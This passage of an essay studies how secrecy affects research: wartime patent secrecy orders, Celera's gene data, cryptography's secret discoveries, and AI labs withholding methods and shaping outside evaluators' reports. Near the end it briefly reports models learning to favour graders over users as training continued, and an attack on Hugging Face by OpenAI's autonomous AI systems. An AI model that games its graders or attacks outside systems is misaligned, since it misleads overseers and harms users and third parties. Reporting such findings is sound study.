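Officials chose important inventions to keep secret, so secret patents eventually received about 2.5 more citations than others from the same field and year, against an average of 4.6. To avoid mistaking this selection for a benefit of secrecy, Gross used the fact that most secrecy orders ended on the same day. An invention filed in 1940 could stay secret for five years, but one filed in mid-1945 for only a few months. If secrecy reduced later work, the reduction should have been largest for the early inventions.

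They did, among inventors who had no contract with the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), the main wartime research agency:

| Year of filing | Extra wait for a secret patent (years) | Difference in the chance of any later citation (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 2.5 | −6.5 |
| 1941 | 2.3 | −3.9 |
| 1942 | 1.3 | −1.7 |
| 1943 | 0.8 | +2.1 |
| 1944 | 0.4 | +0.4 |
| 1945 | 0.2 | +6.4 |

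The last column compares secret patents with similar ones that officials reviewed but left public. About 86% of all patents in this group received at least one citation. The 1945 figure is probably due to officials tending to choose important inventions, an advantage that longer secrecy erased. Only the 1943 and 1945 figures differ from the 1940 figure by more than chance would easily explain, so the trend is less certain than it looks in the table.

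Gross found no similar trend among the patents that officials reviewed but left public, or in inventors' citations of their own earlier patents. The missing citations were mostly from patents filed three or four years after the original invention, and the gap later faded. Secrecy seems to have delayed other inventors' use of the inventions rather than prevented it.

OSRD contractors showed no loss of citations. They could ask permission to share a secret invention with trusted military suppliers, so enough people may have known about it to develop it further. But they also had government money and a guaranteed customer, which could explain the result equally well.

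The orders also changed what firms worked on. Gross's estimates imply that a firm whose wartime patent applications in a field all became secret was 27 percentage points less likely to patent in that field in 1946–50 than a firm with almost no secret applications. The gap was still about 25 points in 1956–60. Small firms reacted most. Some firms may have kept inventing without applying for patents, but Gross thinks this is unlikely to be the main explanation, because large firms would then have reacted more strongly than small ones.

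To study commercial use, he searched the product catalogues of Du Pont, the largest American chemical company, for 572 new chemical terms from wartime patents. About 10% of the terms from ordinary patents appeared there. Almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 editions, but by 1949 the two groups did not clearly differ. Customers may have lost less than this suggests if other products did the same job.

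The wartime secrecy policy did keep inventions out of public view. New words from the titles of secret patents became much more common in books and other patents in 1945, but not before. This evidence can't show what foreign spies had learned. The Soviet Union copied the plutonium bomb, so an invention's absence from public writing is poor evidence that spies didn't know about it.

Gross could not determine how much the orders slowed whole fields. The patent classes with the most secrecy orders grew quickly before and after the war, so the orders did not stop their growth, but they might have slowed it. Congress continued the power to issue secrecy orders in peacetime, and officials later used it against academic cryptographers, but the orders became rare. Between 2005 and 2015, the Patent Office issued 1,171 among 5.8 million applications.

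### Genes that Celera controlled for two years

Secrecy orders hid inventions and stopped their owners from selling them. The company Celera restricted its data on human genes less severely. In 1998 it set out to compete with the publicly funded Human Genome Project to sequence the human genome, which means reading the order of the chemical units in human DNA. The public project posted its data online within 24 hours. Celera published an incomplete draft in 2001 and then used contracts to control the genes that only it had sequenced, until the public project sequenced them too.

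Anyone could look at Celera's data, and academics could use it for non-commercial research. Companies had to negotiate a licence for any product based on it. Drug companies reportedly paid $5–15 million a year for access, although they knew all the data would be free by 2003.

Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, compared 1,682 Celera genes with 2,851 others that the public project sequenced in the same year. By 2009 scientists had published an average of 1.2 papers on each Celera gene and 2.1 on each of the others. Laboratories offered diagnostic tests based on 3.0% of the Celera genes and 5.4% of the others.

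Part of this gap existed because the public project chose to start with medically promising genes. When Williams adjusted for how much scientists had written about each gene before 2001, the difference in papers shrank from 0.88 to 0.33. She then followed individual genes as they became free and found that research on them increased. Across her tests, she estimates a 20–30% loss of research and products.

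Her most convincing comparison uses only Celera genes. The public project sequenced 1,047 of them in 2002 and 635 in 2003, and earlier scientific interest did not predict which genes came first. Both groups soon had similar numbers of new papers per year, but several years afterwards researchers had still linked fewer of the 2003 genes to a disease or other trait. The data are consistent with each extra year of restriction putting knowledge of a gene permanently one year behind. A fixed delay had the same effect in the four-lab AI example.

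Celera's restriction on commercial use held back research even though the data were visible. A company with an idea for a test had to describe it to Celera to get a licence, and Celera could then have developed the idea itself. Some academics were also unsure what the contract allowed. One told Williams she did not know whether she could share the data with her own graduate students.

Williams could not rule out that scientists worked on other genes instead. Celera's genes made up only 6% of the total, so scientists had plenty of alternatives. If each gene would otherwise have attracted equal attention and nobody switched, losing 25% of the research on 6% of genes would reduce research on the whole genome by 1.5%. Any switching would make the overall loss smaller.

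Celera may have sped up the field as a whole. After it entered the race, the public project moved its target completion date from 2005 to 2003. Sequencing every gene up to two years earlier could easily outweigh the research lost on a few of them. Williams measured how much the restriction reduced research once Celera had entered, so her result does not show that genetics would have advanced faster without the company.

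Later work on gene patents found much less harm. Sampat and Williams (2019), in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, compared successful and unsuccessful patent applications and concluded that, on average, gene patents had no important effect on later research or investment. One possible reason for the difference is that a patent publishes the invention, while Celera's contracts limited who could pass the data on.

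### Cheaper access to engineered mice

In the 1990s DuPont controlled patents on two ways of engineering laboratory mice. Cre-lox lets scientists switch off a gene in chosen tissues, and the Onco technology makes mice prone to cancer. Researchers needed costly licences and had to report their progress to DuPont every year. In 1998 and 1999, agreements between DuPont and the US National Institutes of Health replaced these terms with a one-page form and a small fee for academics.

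Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2016), in *Of Mice and Academics*, compared these mice with mice made by methods the agreements did not cover. They linked 2,171 mice to the papers that first described them, according to a summary by the American Economic Association, *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016). About a tenth of the papers concerned Cre-lox or Onco mice. Williams cites an early draft, which found that these papers received 20–40% more citations after access improved.

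Most of the new citations came from researchers who had not used that mouse before, and they took the work into new subjects. Research grew most where the old terms had been most restrictive. In a 2009 draft, Murray and colleagues reported that Cre-lox mice gained citations mainly in basic research and Onco mice mainly in applied research. Scientists had struggled to get Cre-lox mice at all, whereas they could get Onco mice but needed further licences as their work came closer to a product.

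Easier access did not reduce the creation of new engineered mice. This is evidence against the worry that openness removes the reason to invent, but companies might react differently, since academics depend more on publications and citations than on royalties. The size of the increase in research is also uncertain, because some scientists may have switched from other mice to the newly accessible ones. That would reduce research on the comparison group, so the gap between the groups would overstate the total increase. The agreements did not reveal a secret, since scientists could already read how the mice were made.

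### Publishing patent applications after 18 months

Until 2000, an American patent application became public only when the Patent Office granted the patent, which took about three and a half years on average. A 1999 law required the office to publish applications 18 months after filing. Congress wanted to stop American inventors from repeating work that foreign competitors had already done. Twenty-six Nobel laureates opposed the change, arguing that it would harm inventors and lead to fewer new inventions.

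In *Patent Publication and Innovation*, Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2022) studied 316,563 American applications from 1998 to 2003 for inventions that also had European applications. The European office had always published at 18 months, so the European versions show how citations would have changed without the new American rule. After the rule took effect, American patents received 14.7% more citations over ten years, and the first few arrived 25–29% sooner. In the version of the paper published in 2023, they estimate that the rule brought disclosure forward by about a year and a half.

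Duplication also seems to have fallen. Patents that had been very similar became less alike, and applicants abandoned fewer applications. Patents on distant but related inventions began to overlap more, as one would expect if inventors were building on each other's work.

The laureates' fears did not come true in these data. Firms whose inventions the rule made public about 16 months earlier than average raised their research spending by 4%. This is weaker evidence than the comparison with Europe, because those firms worked in fields where patents had taken a long time to be granted, and other changes may have favoured the same fields.

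Companies also made deals sooner. Hegde and Luo found in *Patent Publication and the Market for Ideas* that licensing delays in biomedicine fell by about ten months. *Forced Out of the Closet*, a study of patents from 1976 to 1996, found that major inventions took longest to get through the patent office, so the rule probably mattered most for them.

The European office was already publishing the same inventions, so Hegde and colleagues measured the benefit of putting information where Americans were likely to look for it. Revealing something completely unknown should have a larger effect. However, some of the extra citations may only mean that American documents had become easier to find. The law also let inventors keep an application secret until the patent was granted if they gave up foreign protection.

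### Does protecting secrets encourage more research?

The best evidence in favour of secrecy comes from American states that strengthened the rights of companies whose trade secrets were stolen. The states adopted a model law, the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, at different times, so researchers can compare them. Png (2017), in *Law and Innovation*, found that between 1979 and 1998 the law was associated with 3.2% more research spending at the average pharmaceutical company and 3.1% more at the average maker of computers and office equipment. Companies that made soap or industrial machinery showed no significant change.

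An increase of about 3% in research spending is believable, and it supports the view that companies invest more when they can keep their results secret. But more spending does not guarantee faster progress in a field. In *Secrecy and Patents*, Png found that the same law was associated with 38.6% fewer patents after one year and smaller reductions later, which means companies were disclosing much less of their research. Ganglmair and Reimers (2024) found that stronger protection reduced patents on processes the most. A process is easier to hide than a product because customers never see it. Their simulations suggest that this loss of disclosure could have a large effect on later inventions.

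So Png's result holds up as evidence about incentives, but none of these studies shows that secrecy made a whole field advance faster.

Boudreau and Lakhani (2015), in *"Open" disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse*, ran a randomised experiment on how the timing of disclosure affects both incentives and results. Over two weeks, 733 people tried to improve an algorithm for a biology problem, with rewards for the best performers. Some groups could see and reuse each other's attempts straight away, while others saw them only at the end.

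People who kept their work private until the end were more likely to take part and worked harder, according to the Innovation Growth Lab's summary. They also tried a wider range of approaches, but spent much of their effort on poor ones. The groups that shared produced better algorithms at lower cost. Boudreau and Lakhani warn that this may not hold for other problems. Because members of a group influenced each other, the experiment effectively compared a few groups rather than 733 separate people.

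Sharing narrowed the range of approaches tried in this contest, whereas cheaper access to mice widened the range of research. The contestants all worked on the same task and could copy whoever was ahead, but new laboratories could use the mice to study their own questions. Keeping a partial solution secret may therefore preserve some variety, but restricting a general tool is more likely to reduce it.

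### How far these results apply to AI

Except for the trade-secret studies and the contest, this research measures what other people did with a discovery and gives little evidence about the pace of the group that kept it. Inventors cited their own earlier patents about as often whether or not secrecy delayed everyone else, so withholding an idea did not seem to stop them from using it. This is consistent with the earlier example of an AI lab that stopped sharing and continued at the same pace. None of these studies measures what a lab loses when its rivals stop publishing too.

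The firms under secrecy orders are a poor guide to the incentives of AI labs. They couldn't sell their inventions, and many left the field. An AI lab can hide a training method and still sell the model it produces, so AI labs are more like the companies Png studied.

The restrictions also covered only a small share of discoveries. Officials ordered secrecy for about one patent application in 25, and Celera controlled 6% of genes, so researchers who lost access to one discovery could work on many others. If the leading AI labs all withhold most of their best methods, outsiders will have fewer good alternatives, and the loss could be greater than the 20–30% that Williams found.

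However, AI methods may spread sooner through distillation and employees who change jobs. Evidence on how efficiently different AI developers use their compute is a more direct test of their gains from secret methods than any study of patents or genes.

The length of the restriction also matters. Celera's customers knew that the data would be free by 2003, so a scientist who couldn't afford access could wait. AI labs have set no date for publishing what they now withhold, which gives their rivals a stronger reason to repeat the work. This duplication wastes effort, but it may also shorten the time the work stays secret.

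## Cryptography: secret discoveries and their public rediscovery

In the 1970s, cryptographers working in secret made several discoveries that academics later made independently. Dated documents from both groups show how long each secret lead lasted and what each group did with the same idea.

### Encryption without a shared secret

For most of history, the sender and receiver of a coded message needed the same secret key, and someone had to deliver it safely beforehand. Armed forces spent heavily on these deliveries. In public-key cryptography, the receiver publishes one key and keeps a second key private. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt a message that only the private key can decrypt.

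This requires a calculation that is easy to do but very hard to reverse without extra information. Multiplying two large primes is easy, for example, but working out the primes from their product is very hard. In the earliest practical version, a receiver might choose the primes 5 and 7 and publish their product, 35. To send the number 2, the sender divides $2^{35}$ by 35 and sends the remainder, 18. The receiver knows the primes and so can find the number that reverses this step, which is 11 because $35 \times 11$ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by $(5-1)(7-1) = 24$. Dividing $18^{11}$ by 35 leaves a remainder of 2, the original message. Anyone can split 35 into 5 and 7, so real systems use primes of a hundred digits or more.

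### The same idea at GCHQ and in American universities

In 1969 the British military asked James Ellis, a cryptographer at the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, to look for ways to avoid the problem of delivering encryption keys. In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, Ellis recalled assuming that secure communication was impossible without a shared secret until he read a wartime report from Bell Telephone. Its unknown author proposed that the person receiving a call add noise to the line and then subtract it, since only that person would know the noise. Ellis saw that nobody needed to share a secret in advance if the receiver took part in the encryption. In January 1970 he circulated a proof that the same was possible for written messages. The proof relied on imaginary tables far too large to build, and his colleagues spent more than three years looking for a practical method.

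Clifford Cocks, a number theorist, joined GCHQ in September 1973. About six weeks later, his mentor mentioned the puzzle to him, and Cocks solved it in half an hour, according to his account in Singh's *The Alternative History of Public-Key Cryptography* (1999). He described his method, which involves multiplying primes, in *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'*, dated November 20. His friend Malcolm Williamson tried to prove him wrong but instead found another method, which he wrote up in January 1974. Williamson later simplified it into a way for two people to agree on a secret number over an open line.

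Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University presented the idea of public-key cryptography at a conference in June 1976. In November they published what is now known as Diffie–Hellman key exchange, the same method as Williamson's simplified one. In April 1977, Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT described RSA, a slightly more general form of Cocks's method.

GCHQ took 46 months to go from Ellis's proof to Cocks's solution, while the academics took ten months to go from the conference paper to RSA. These are only two cases, and GCHQ might have been just as fast if it had hired Cocks in 1970. But Diffie and Hellman had been stuck at the same point as Ellis, and publishing brought the problem to mathematicians they didn't employ, whereas GCHQ had to wait until the right person joined.

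### Why GCHQ made little use of its discovery

Computers of the early 1970s were too slow for the method. In *Thoughts on Cheaper Non-Secret Encryption* (1976), Williamson guessed that a minicomputer would need about five minutes to produce 1,600 bits of key, though he thought special hardware could make the method fast enough for telegraph messages. He had put off writing the paper partly because he had come to doubt the whole theory. He had no proof that his method was secure, although he admitted that ordinary ciphers had none either.

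Academics had the same slow computers and no better proof, but anyone could test their idea, improve it and find uses for it as computing became cheaper. Diffie and Hellman also introduced digital signatures, which let people check who sent a message. Ellis's history describes no equivalent in the secret work. In 2016 Robert Hannigan, then the director of GCHQ, said in *Front doors and strong locks* that the cost of processing had made early development difficult and that the internet later made the technology essential.

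GCHQ's managers did not foresee that demand. When Diffie and Hellman applied for a patent in 1976, Williamson wanted to reveal the British work to block them, but his superiors refused. RSA Data Security, which sold RSA products, was bought for $200 million in 1996. GCHQ announced its discoveries only in December 1997, almost 28 years after Ellis's proof. The dates are based on documents that GCHQ itself released, but Diffie accepted the claim, according to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*. He had visited Ellis in 1982 after hearing a rumour, but Ellis told him only that the academics had done much more with the idea than GCHQ had.

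### An attack known in 1974 and published in 1990

Around 1974, IBM designed the cipher that became the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977 for civilian use. IBM received technical advice from the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones. DES scrambles a message in 16 rounds, mixing in part of a secret key each time.

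Differential cryptanalysis is a way of breaking such ciphers by tracking how differences between inputs change the output. The attacker gets the target machine to encrypt pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way. In each round, DES combines message bits with key bits by an operation written $\oplus$, which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match. For two messages $a$ and $b$ and a key $k$, the key cancels out:

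$$(a \oplus k) \oplus (b \oplus k) = a \oplus b$$

The attacker therefore knows how the two results differ without knowing the key. DES then replaces the results with values from fixed tables called S-boxes, and some differences come out of these tables more often than others. *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (Coppersmith, 1994) gives an example in which one input difference produces the same output difference in 8 of 32 possible pairs. An even spread across the 16 possible output differences would give 2. The attacker follows the most likely differences through the rounds, looks for pairs that come out as predicted, and can gradually work out the key from them.

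Coppersmith, who helped design DES, wrote that IBM's team knew about differential cryptanalysis by 1974 and chose the S-boxes to resist it. After discussions with the NSA, the team kept its reasons secret. Explaining the choice would have revealed an attack that worked against many ciphers, and the United States would have lost part of its lead in codebreaking.

Critics suspected that the silence hid a deliberate weakness. The NSA did seek one weakness, a shorter key, but the key's length was public. According to a declassified NSA history, the agency tried to persuade IBM to shorten the key from 64 bits to 48, and they settled on 56. The eight-bit reduction made the key 256 times faster to find by trying every possible value.

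In *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems*, Biham and Shamir (1990) broke an eight-round version of DES in a few minutes on a personal computer. They later estimated that breaking the full 16 rounds would take about 160 trillion chosen messages, too many to be practical. Other designers had not known to protect their ciphers against this kind of attack. Such attacks broke FEAL, a cipher from the Japanese company NTT, in 1988 and 1990. Secrecy therefore left some users outside the United States with weak ciphers, and that weakness could help American codebreakers.

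### How long the leads lasted

| Discovery | Made in secret | Published by others | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea of public-key cryptography | January 1970 | June 1976 | 6.4 years |
| RSA | November 1973 | April 1977 | 3.4 years |
| Diffie–Hellman key exchange | 1974 or 1975 | November 1976 | 1 to 3 years |
| Differential cryptanalysis | by 1974 | 1990 | 16 years |

The outsiders made these discoveries independently, so the lags show how long rediscovery took when nothing useful leaked. Once academics took up the problem of delivering keys, they published in ten months what GCHQ had found over about five years. Differential cryptanalysis probably stayed secret for longer because few people outside the agencies studied how to attack modern ciphers. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) reports that even in 1982 the whole public field had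 only a few dozen researchers, who published fewer than 100 papers a year.

AI has far more researchers working on similar problems at rival companies than cryptography did, so a secret AI method is likely to be rediscovered sooner than these discoveries were. But the four cases may understate how long secrets can last, because outsiders can't count the discoveries the agencies still keep secret.

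GCHQ was years ahead on public-key cryptography but gained little from its lead, whereas IBM could apply differential cryptanalysis immediately. If GCHQ had published Cocks's note in 1973, the public would have had RSA more than three years earlier. Slow computers would have limited its use at first, but researchers could have started sooner on making it faster.

### The NSA's attempts to restrain publication

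NSA officials feared that academic papers would lead foreign governments to adopt better codes or help them break American ones. In July 1977 an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which was organising a conference with several papers on cryptography. He warned that presenting them without government approval might break arms export law. He gave only his home address, and a Senate committee later found that he had acted on his own. The conference went ahead. Professors presented some students' papers so that the universities would defend the speakers if necessary. *Science* magazine's report on the affair brought the research more attention.

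The government also imposed secrecy orders, of the kind Gross studied, on an encryption device from the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee and on a voice scrambler that three Seattle engineers planned to sell. It lifted both in 1978 after protests. The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, circulated a draft law that would have let a new board restrict sensitive cryptographic material for up to five years, but it made no progress in Congress. Some of his staff preferred to do nothing, because any public discussion might prompt other countries to buy better equipment.

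Research funding gave the NSA another form of control. The National Science Foundation let the NSA comment on grant proposals but kept the final decision. In 1980 the NSA objected to proposals from Adleman and Rivest and suggested that they ask the NSA for support instead. The foundation approved Adleman's grant about five months later. Rivest waited just over a year while MIT negotiated the reporting rules.

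A study group of academics and the NSA's top lawyer then recommended a voluntary system in which authors would send manuscripts to the NSA and to journals at the same time. The agency could ask for changes or delays, but authors could refuse. The Wisconsin inventor, George Davida, was the only member to dissent, partly because he feared the system would become compulsory. By 1982 the NSA had seen about 46 papers and raised concerns about two, which it resolved with the authors.

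The review therefore seems to have delayed very little research, although these figures don't count anyone who avoided the subject. Wallerstein doubted that the system would work in other fields, because cryptography was small, produced few worrying papers and had an agency with the expertise to judge them. The NSA was not satisfied, because a "blockbuster" paper might still get through.

Export controls lasted longer. American law treated encryption products as munitions, so companies needed a licence to sell them abroad. According to the journalist Steven Levy (2001), discussing his book *Crypto*, companies could not export mass-market software containing DES until late 1999. A purpose-built machine had found a DES key in under three days in 1998. In January 2000 the government relaxed the rules for most commercial encryption. Foreign researchers could read American papers throughout, so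 the controls probably slowed the use of strong encryption more than the research behind it.

### Whether open scrutiny makes ciphers stronger

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captures the system, so only the key needs to be secret. Many cryptographers go further and say that designers should publish their systems, because other people find flaws that the designers miss. Schneier (1999) wrote in *Crypto-Gram* that public security is always more secure than proprietary security.

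Williamson's 1976 paper shows that a closed group has fewer people to check its work. He suspected a flaw in one of his shortcuts but could not find it, so he asked his colleagues, the only people he could ask, to look for it. By contrast, Hellman and Ralph Merkle published a public-key system based on a different mathematical puzzle, which GCHQ had not thought of. Within a few years, other researchers found that the system was weak, so people knew not to rely on it.

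DES is evidence against Schneier's "always". Its designers protected it against an attack that public researchers would not describe for another 16 years, so secret expertise made the cipher stronger than open research could have at the time. Outside critics wrongly suspected the S-boxes, but they correctly warned in the 1970s that the key was too short. They could spot that problem because the government had published the cipher itself.

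Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, accept that hiding a design can make an attacker's work harder, but they object to relying on secrecy because a flaw exists whether or not anyone has published it. They note that openness improves security only if capable people examine the system and its developers fix what they find. In the 1970s, many of the people most capable of examining a cryptographic system worked for the NSA.

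Secret agencies have another lasting advantage: they can read academic papers, while academics can't read theirs. According to the NSA history, the agency later used RSA's technique to exchange keys between its STU-III secure telephones. The AI lab in the earlier example that stops sharing while its rivals continue has the same advantage. Outsiders don't know which foreign ciphers the NSA broke with differential cryptanalysis, so they can't tell how much the agencies gained from their own secrets.

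Hannigan said GCHQ began to share more as academic research expanded and the public came to depend on encryption. It promptly published several of Cocks's later advances. It also released details of a failed design meant to withstand quantum computers, so that outside researchers could learn why the problem was hard.

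## How AI labs stopped publishing, and what they now withhold

AI research moved from open publication towards secrecy, the reverse of cryptography, which moved from secret agencies into universities. The leading AI companies' reasons for withholding work also changed. In 2019, OpenAI was worried about misuse and had no product to protect. By 2025, Google's researchers were describing rules meant to keep ideas from competitors.

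### From the transformer to GPT-4

In June 2017, eight researchers published Google's design for the transformer, which is behind much of the measured progress in algorithms. Publishing it greatly helped Google's future rivals, including OpenAI, which used the design in its first GPT model a year later.

In its charter of April 2018, OpenAI predicted that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less, but would make sharing safety research more important. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. OpenAI feared that people would use the model to mass-produce fake news and spam. It published a paper on the method but withheld the full model, the training code and the data, releasing only a version less than a tenth of the size. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August. In November it released the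 full model, saying that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

The delay barely slowed other researchers. In August, two Brown University graduate students released their own model of the same size, trained with about $50,000 worth of computing. OpenAI's safety motive is believable, because it had nothing to sell at the time and released the model once its fears had not come true. Some critics still called the staged release a publicity stunt, and it did attract attention.

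Money mattered more a year later, when OpenAI withheld GPT-3's weights (the trained parameters) and sold access to the model over the internet. The company's 2020 paper on GPT-3 still described the model's size, design and training data. OpenAI said that sales would pay for research and that it could cut off customers who misused the model.

The GPT-4 report of March 2023 left out the model's size, architecture, hardware, training compute, data and training method. OpenAI cited both competition and safety. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more important reason at the time, though he expected that to change.

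### Google and Meta

By early 2024, the top AI companies were asking employees to keep advances secret and in some cases to stop publishing papers, according to Semafor. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, had a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI (excerpted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research*, 2025). Researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. Three former researchers said the laboratory was most reluctant to share ideas that competitors could exploit, or results that made Google's Gemini models look bad. One current researcher said they could not imagine Google publishing the transformer today.

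In the earlier example of four labs, a six-month delay set each lab back only once, but this assumes every idea eventually comes out. If vetting blocks the most useful papers altogether, the effect is closer to permanent secrecy, and outsiders cannot count the blocked papers.

Meta stayed open longer. From 2023 it let people download the weights of its Llama models. In July 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that releasing the weights did not hurt Meta's revenue because the company did not make money by selling access to models. A year later he wrote that more capable AI would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it released. In April 2026 Meta launched a new flagship model, Muse Spark, without releasing the weights.

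Zuckerberg gave a safety reason, but Meta's commercial position had also changed. Its Llama 4 models disappointed many users in spring 2025, and Meta then offered researchers at rival labs enormous pay packages to join it. Spending that much on researchers gave Meta more reason to keep their ideas secret.

### Measuring the change

In 2015 John Ioannidis, who studies how scientists work at Stanford University, was the first to publicly question the lack of peer-reviewed research from Theranos, the blood-testing company later exposed as a fraud. In 2026 he and his colleagues looked for papers from all 317 private AI companies valued at more than $1 billion at any time between 1998 and 2025. The journalist 许 (2026) described the results in the *China Science Daily* article *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* ("More than half of AI start-ups have never published a research paper").

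Ioannidis and his colleagues counted the journal articles, conference papers, reviews and preprints that had a company researcher as first or corresponding author. They found 2,077, an average of about 6.6 per company, but more than half of the companies had none. In 2025 the companies produced about one in a thousand of all AI papers. The top 5% of companies received over 90% of the citations, and OpenAI alone received nearly 40%. At OpenAI, only eight of about 4,500 employees had published five or more qualifying papers.

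These figures show that valuable AI companies publish little, but not that they publish less than they used to. The study covers private start-ups, so it leaves out Google and Meta, whose changed publishing habits matter a great deal to other researchers. Many of the 317 companies sell applications of AI and may never have had a new method to publish.

Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and code, raised another objection. The study did not count the blog posts, technical reports, code and data that AI companies release directly because peer review can take months or years. Ghosh thinks what matters is whether a company releases enough code, data or weights for other people to check its results and build on them. The GPT-4 report is about a hundred pages long but would not meet that standard.

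*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) addresses Ghosh's question more directly. It scored 13 developers on 100 indicators. About a third concern what goes into a model, such as data and computing, and the rest cover its properties, release and use. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 40 in 2025.

Changes in the index explain part of both the rise in scores in 2024 and the fall in 2025. In 2024 the researchers began asking companies for reports, which revealed information the companies had never published. For 2025 they replaced many of the indicators, and Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) confirms that they made several harder to meet. They also scored four companies for the first time. Six companies supplied no report, so the researchers searched for the information themselves.

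Scores for individual companies are more informative:

| Company | Change in score, 2024 to 2025 | Supplied its own report in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | −37 | no |
| Meta | −29 | yes |
| OpenAI | −14 | yes |
| Google | −6 | yes |
| Anthropic | −5 | no |
| Amazon | −2 | yes |

Mistral's fall may largely reflect the missing report. But Meta and OpenAI did supply reports, and harder questions alone would not obviously lower their scores so much more than Google's or Amazon's. Among the six companies that Wan and colleagues have scored every year, they ranked first and second in 2023 and were in the last two places by 2025. In a few cases, a company withheld information it had previously disclosed. For example, AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025.

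Companies that release a model's weights may still not explain how they made it. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba all let people download their flagship models at the time, but they averaged only 30 points. IBM scored 95, and companies that sell mainly to other businesses generally did well, perhaps because those customers ask more questions before they buy.

### Methods, data, weights and safety findings

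AI companies have a strong commercial reason to hide their methods. A drug company can publish a discovery and still profit from it through a patent, but Nur Ahmed of the University of Arkansas, quoted by Xu, said that AI companies often gain little from disclosing a technical advance. Another researcher, Mohamed Abdalla, pointed out that Google patented parts of the transformer but nobody pays Google for using it. Safety could justify hiding a few methods, but it does not explain why DeepMind would be reluctant to publish results that make Gemini look bad.

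Wan and colleagues found that training data and training compute are among the subjects companies are most secretive about. Companies withhold details of their data partly because of competition, but also because a list of sources could help people decide whom to sue. Anthropic, for example, agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors over its use of their books. This legal motive has little to do with safety or with protecting a technique.

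The safety argument is stronger for weights, because a company cannot recall them once people have downloaded them, and users can remove safeguards by training the model further. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, its researchers trained a version to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. METR (2025), a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed their method. OpenAI then released the gpt-oss weights but withheld those of its most capable models, which were also the ones it could charge most for. Safety and profit both favoured that choice, so we cannot tell from it which mattered more.

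Companies publish safety research more readily, as OpenAI's charter had predicted. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists several joint studies with OpenAI, some of them unflattering, so the company does not hide every embarrassing result. One study found that as reinforcement learning, a type of training, continued, models could increasingly favour what their graders wanted over what users had asked for.

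A DeepMind employee told the Financial Times that the lab had blocked a paper showing Gemini to be less capable or less safe than its rivals. A person close to DeepMind replied that it does not block papers about security vulnerabilities. Wan and colleagues found that companies report many safety tests but often give too little detail for anyone else to repeat them. Outsiders can then read a test's result but cannot judge whether the test was any good.

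### Who controls the evaluators' reports

Companies also influence what outside evaluators say about them. OpenAI read METR's review of the gpt-oss work before publication and had one passage removed. The passage discussed how OpenAI had responded to advice about its risk thresholds, and it compared the company's paper with an earlier draft. OpenAI considers drafts confidential. METR's conclusions stayed the same.

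In September 2026, evaluators seemed likely to gain more freedom after details of an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's autonomous AI systems alarmed the field. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that evaluators working inside AI companies should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". A few days later, OpenAI promised "editorial independence", and its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators employee-like access. But that month Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute.

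Both companies privately asked for significant control over publication, according to two people familiar with the talks cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). The companies feared that findings would reveal trade secrets and that evaluators would take information to rivals. Negotiators discussed having employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two labs at once. Another person with knowledge of earlier dealings with the labs said that information a lab considers valuable property can also be relevant to judging a model's risk. That overlap leads to arguments and redactions even when both sides act in good faith.

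Until at least October 5, Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control over what outside evaluators publish, according to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026). By October 8, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on. Anthropic said that evaluators it has worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish, but that it keeps a right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve whole reports, but that it usually removes confidential details and evaluators can say when it has made large cuts.

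OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, named the company's first four evaluators: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the non-profit takes no payment and has editorial control over its report. OpenAI can ask it to remove intellectual property "and other non-public information", which could cover almost anything. Transluce may tell the public if these cuts seriously affected its conclusions, and it will send the full report to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

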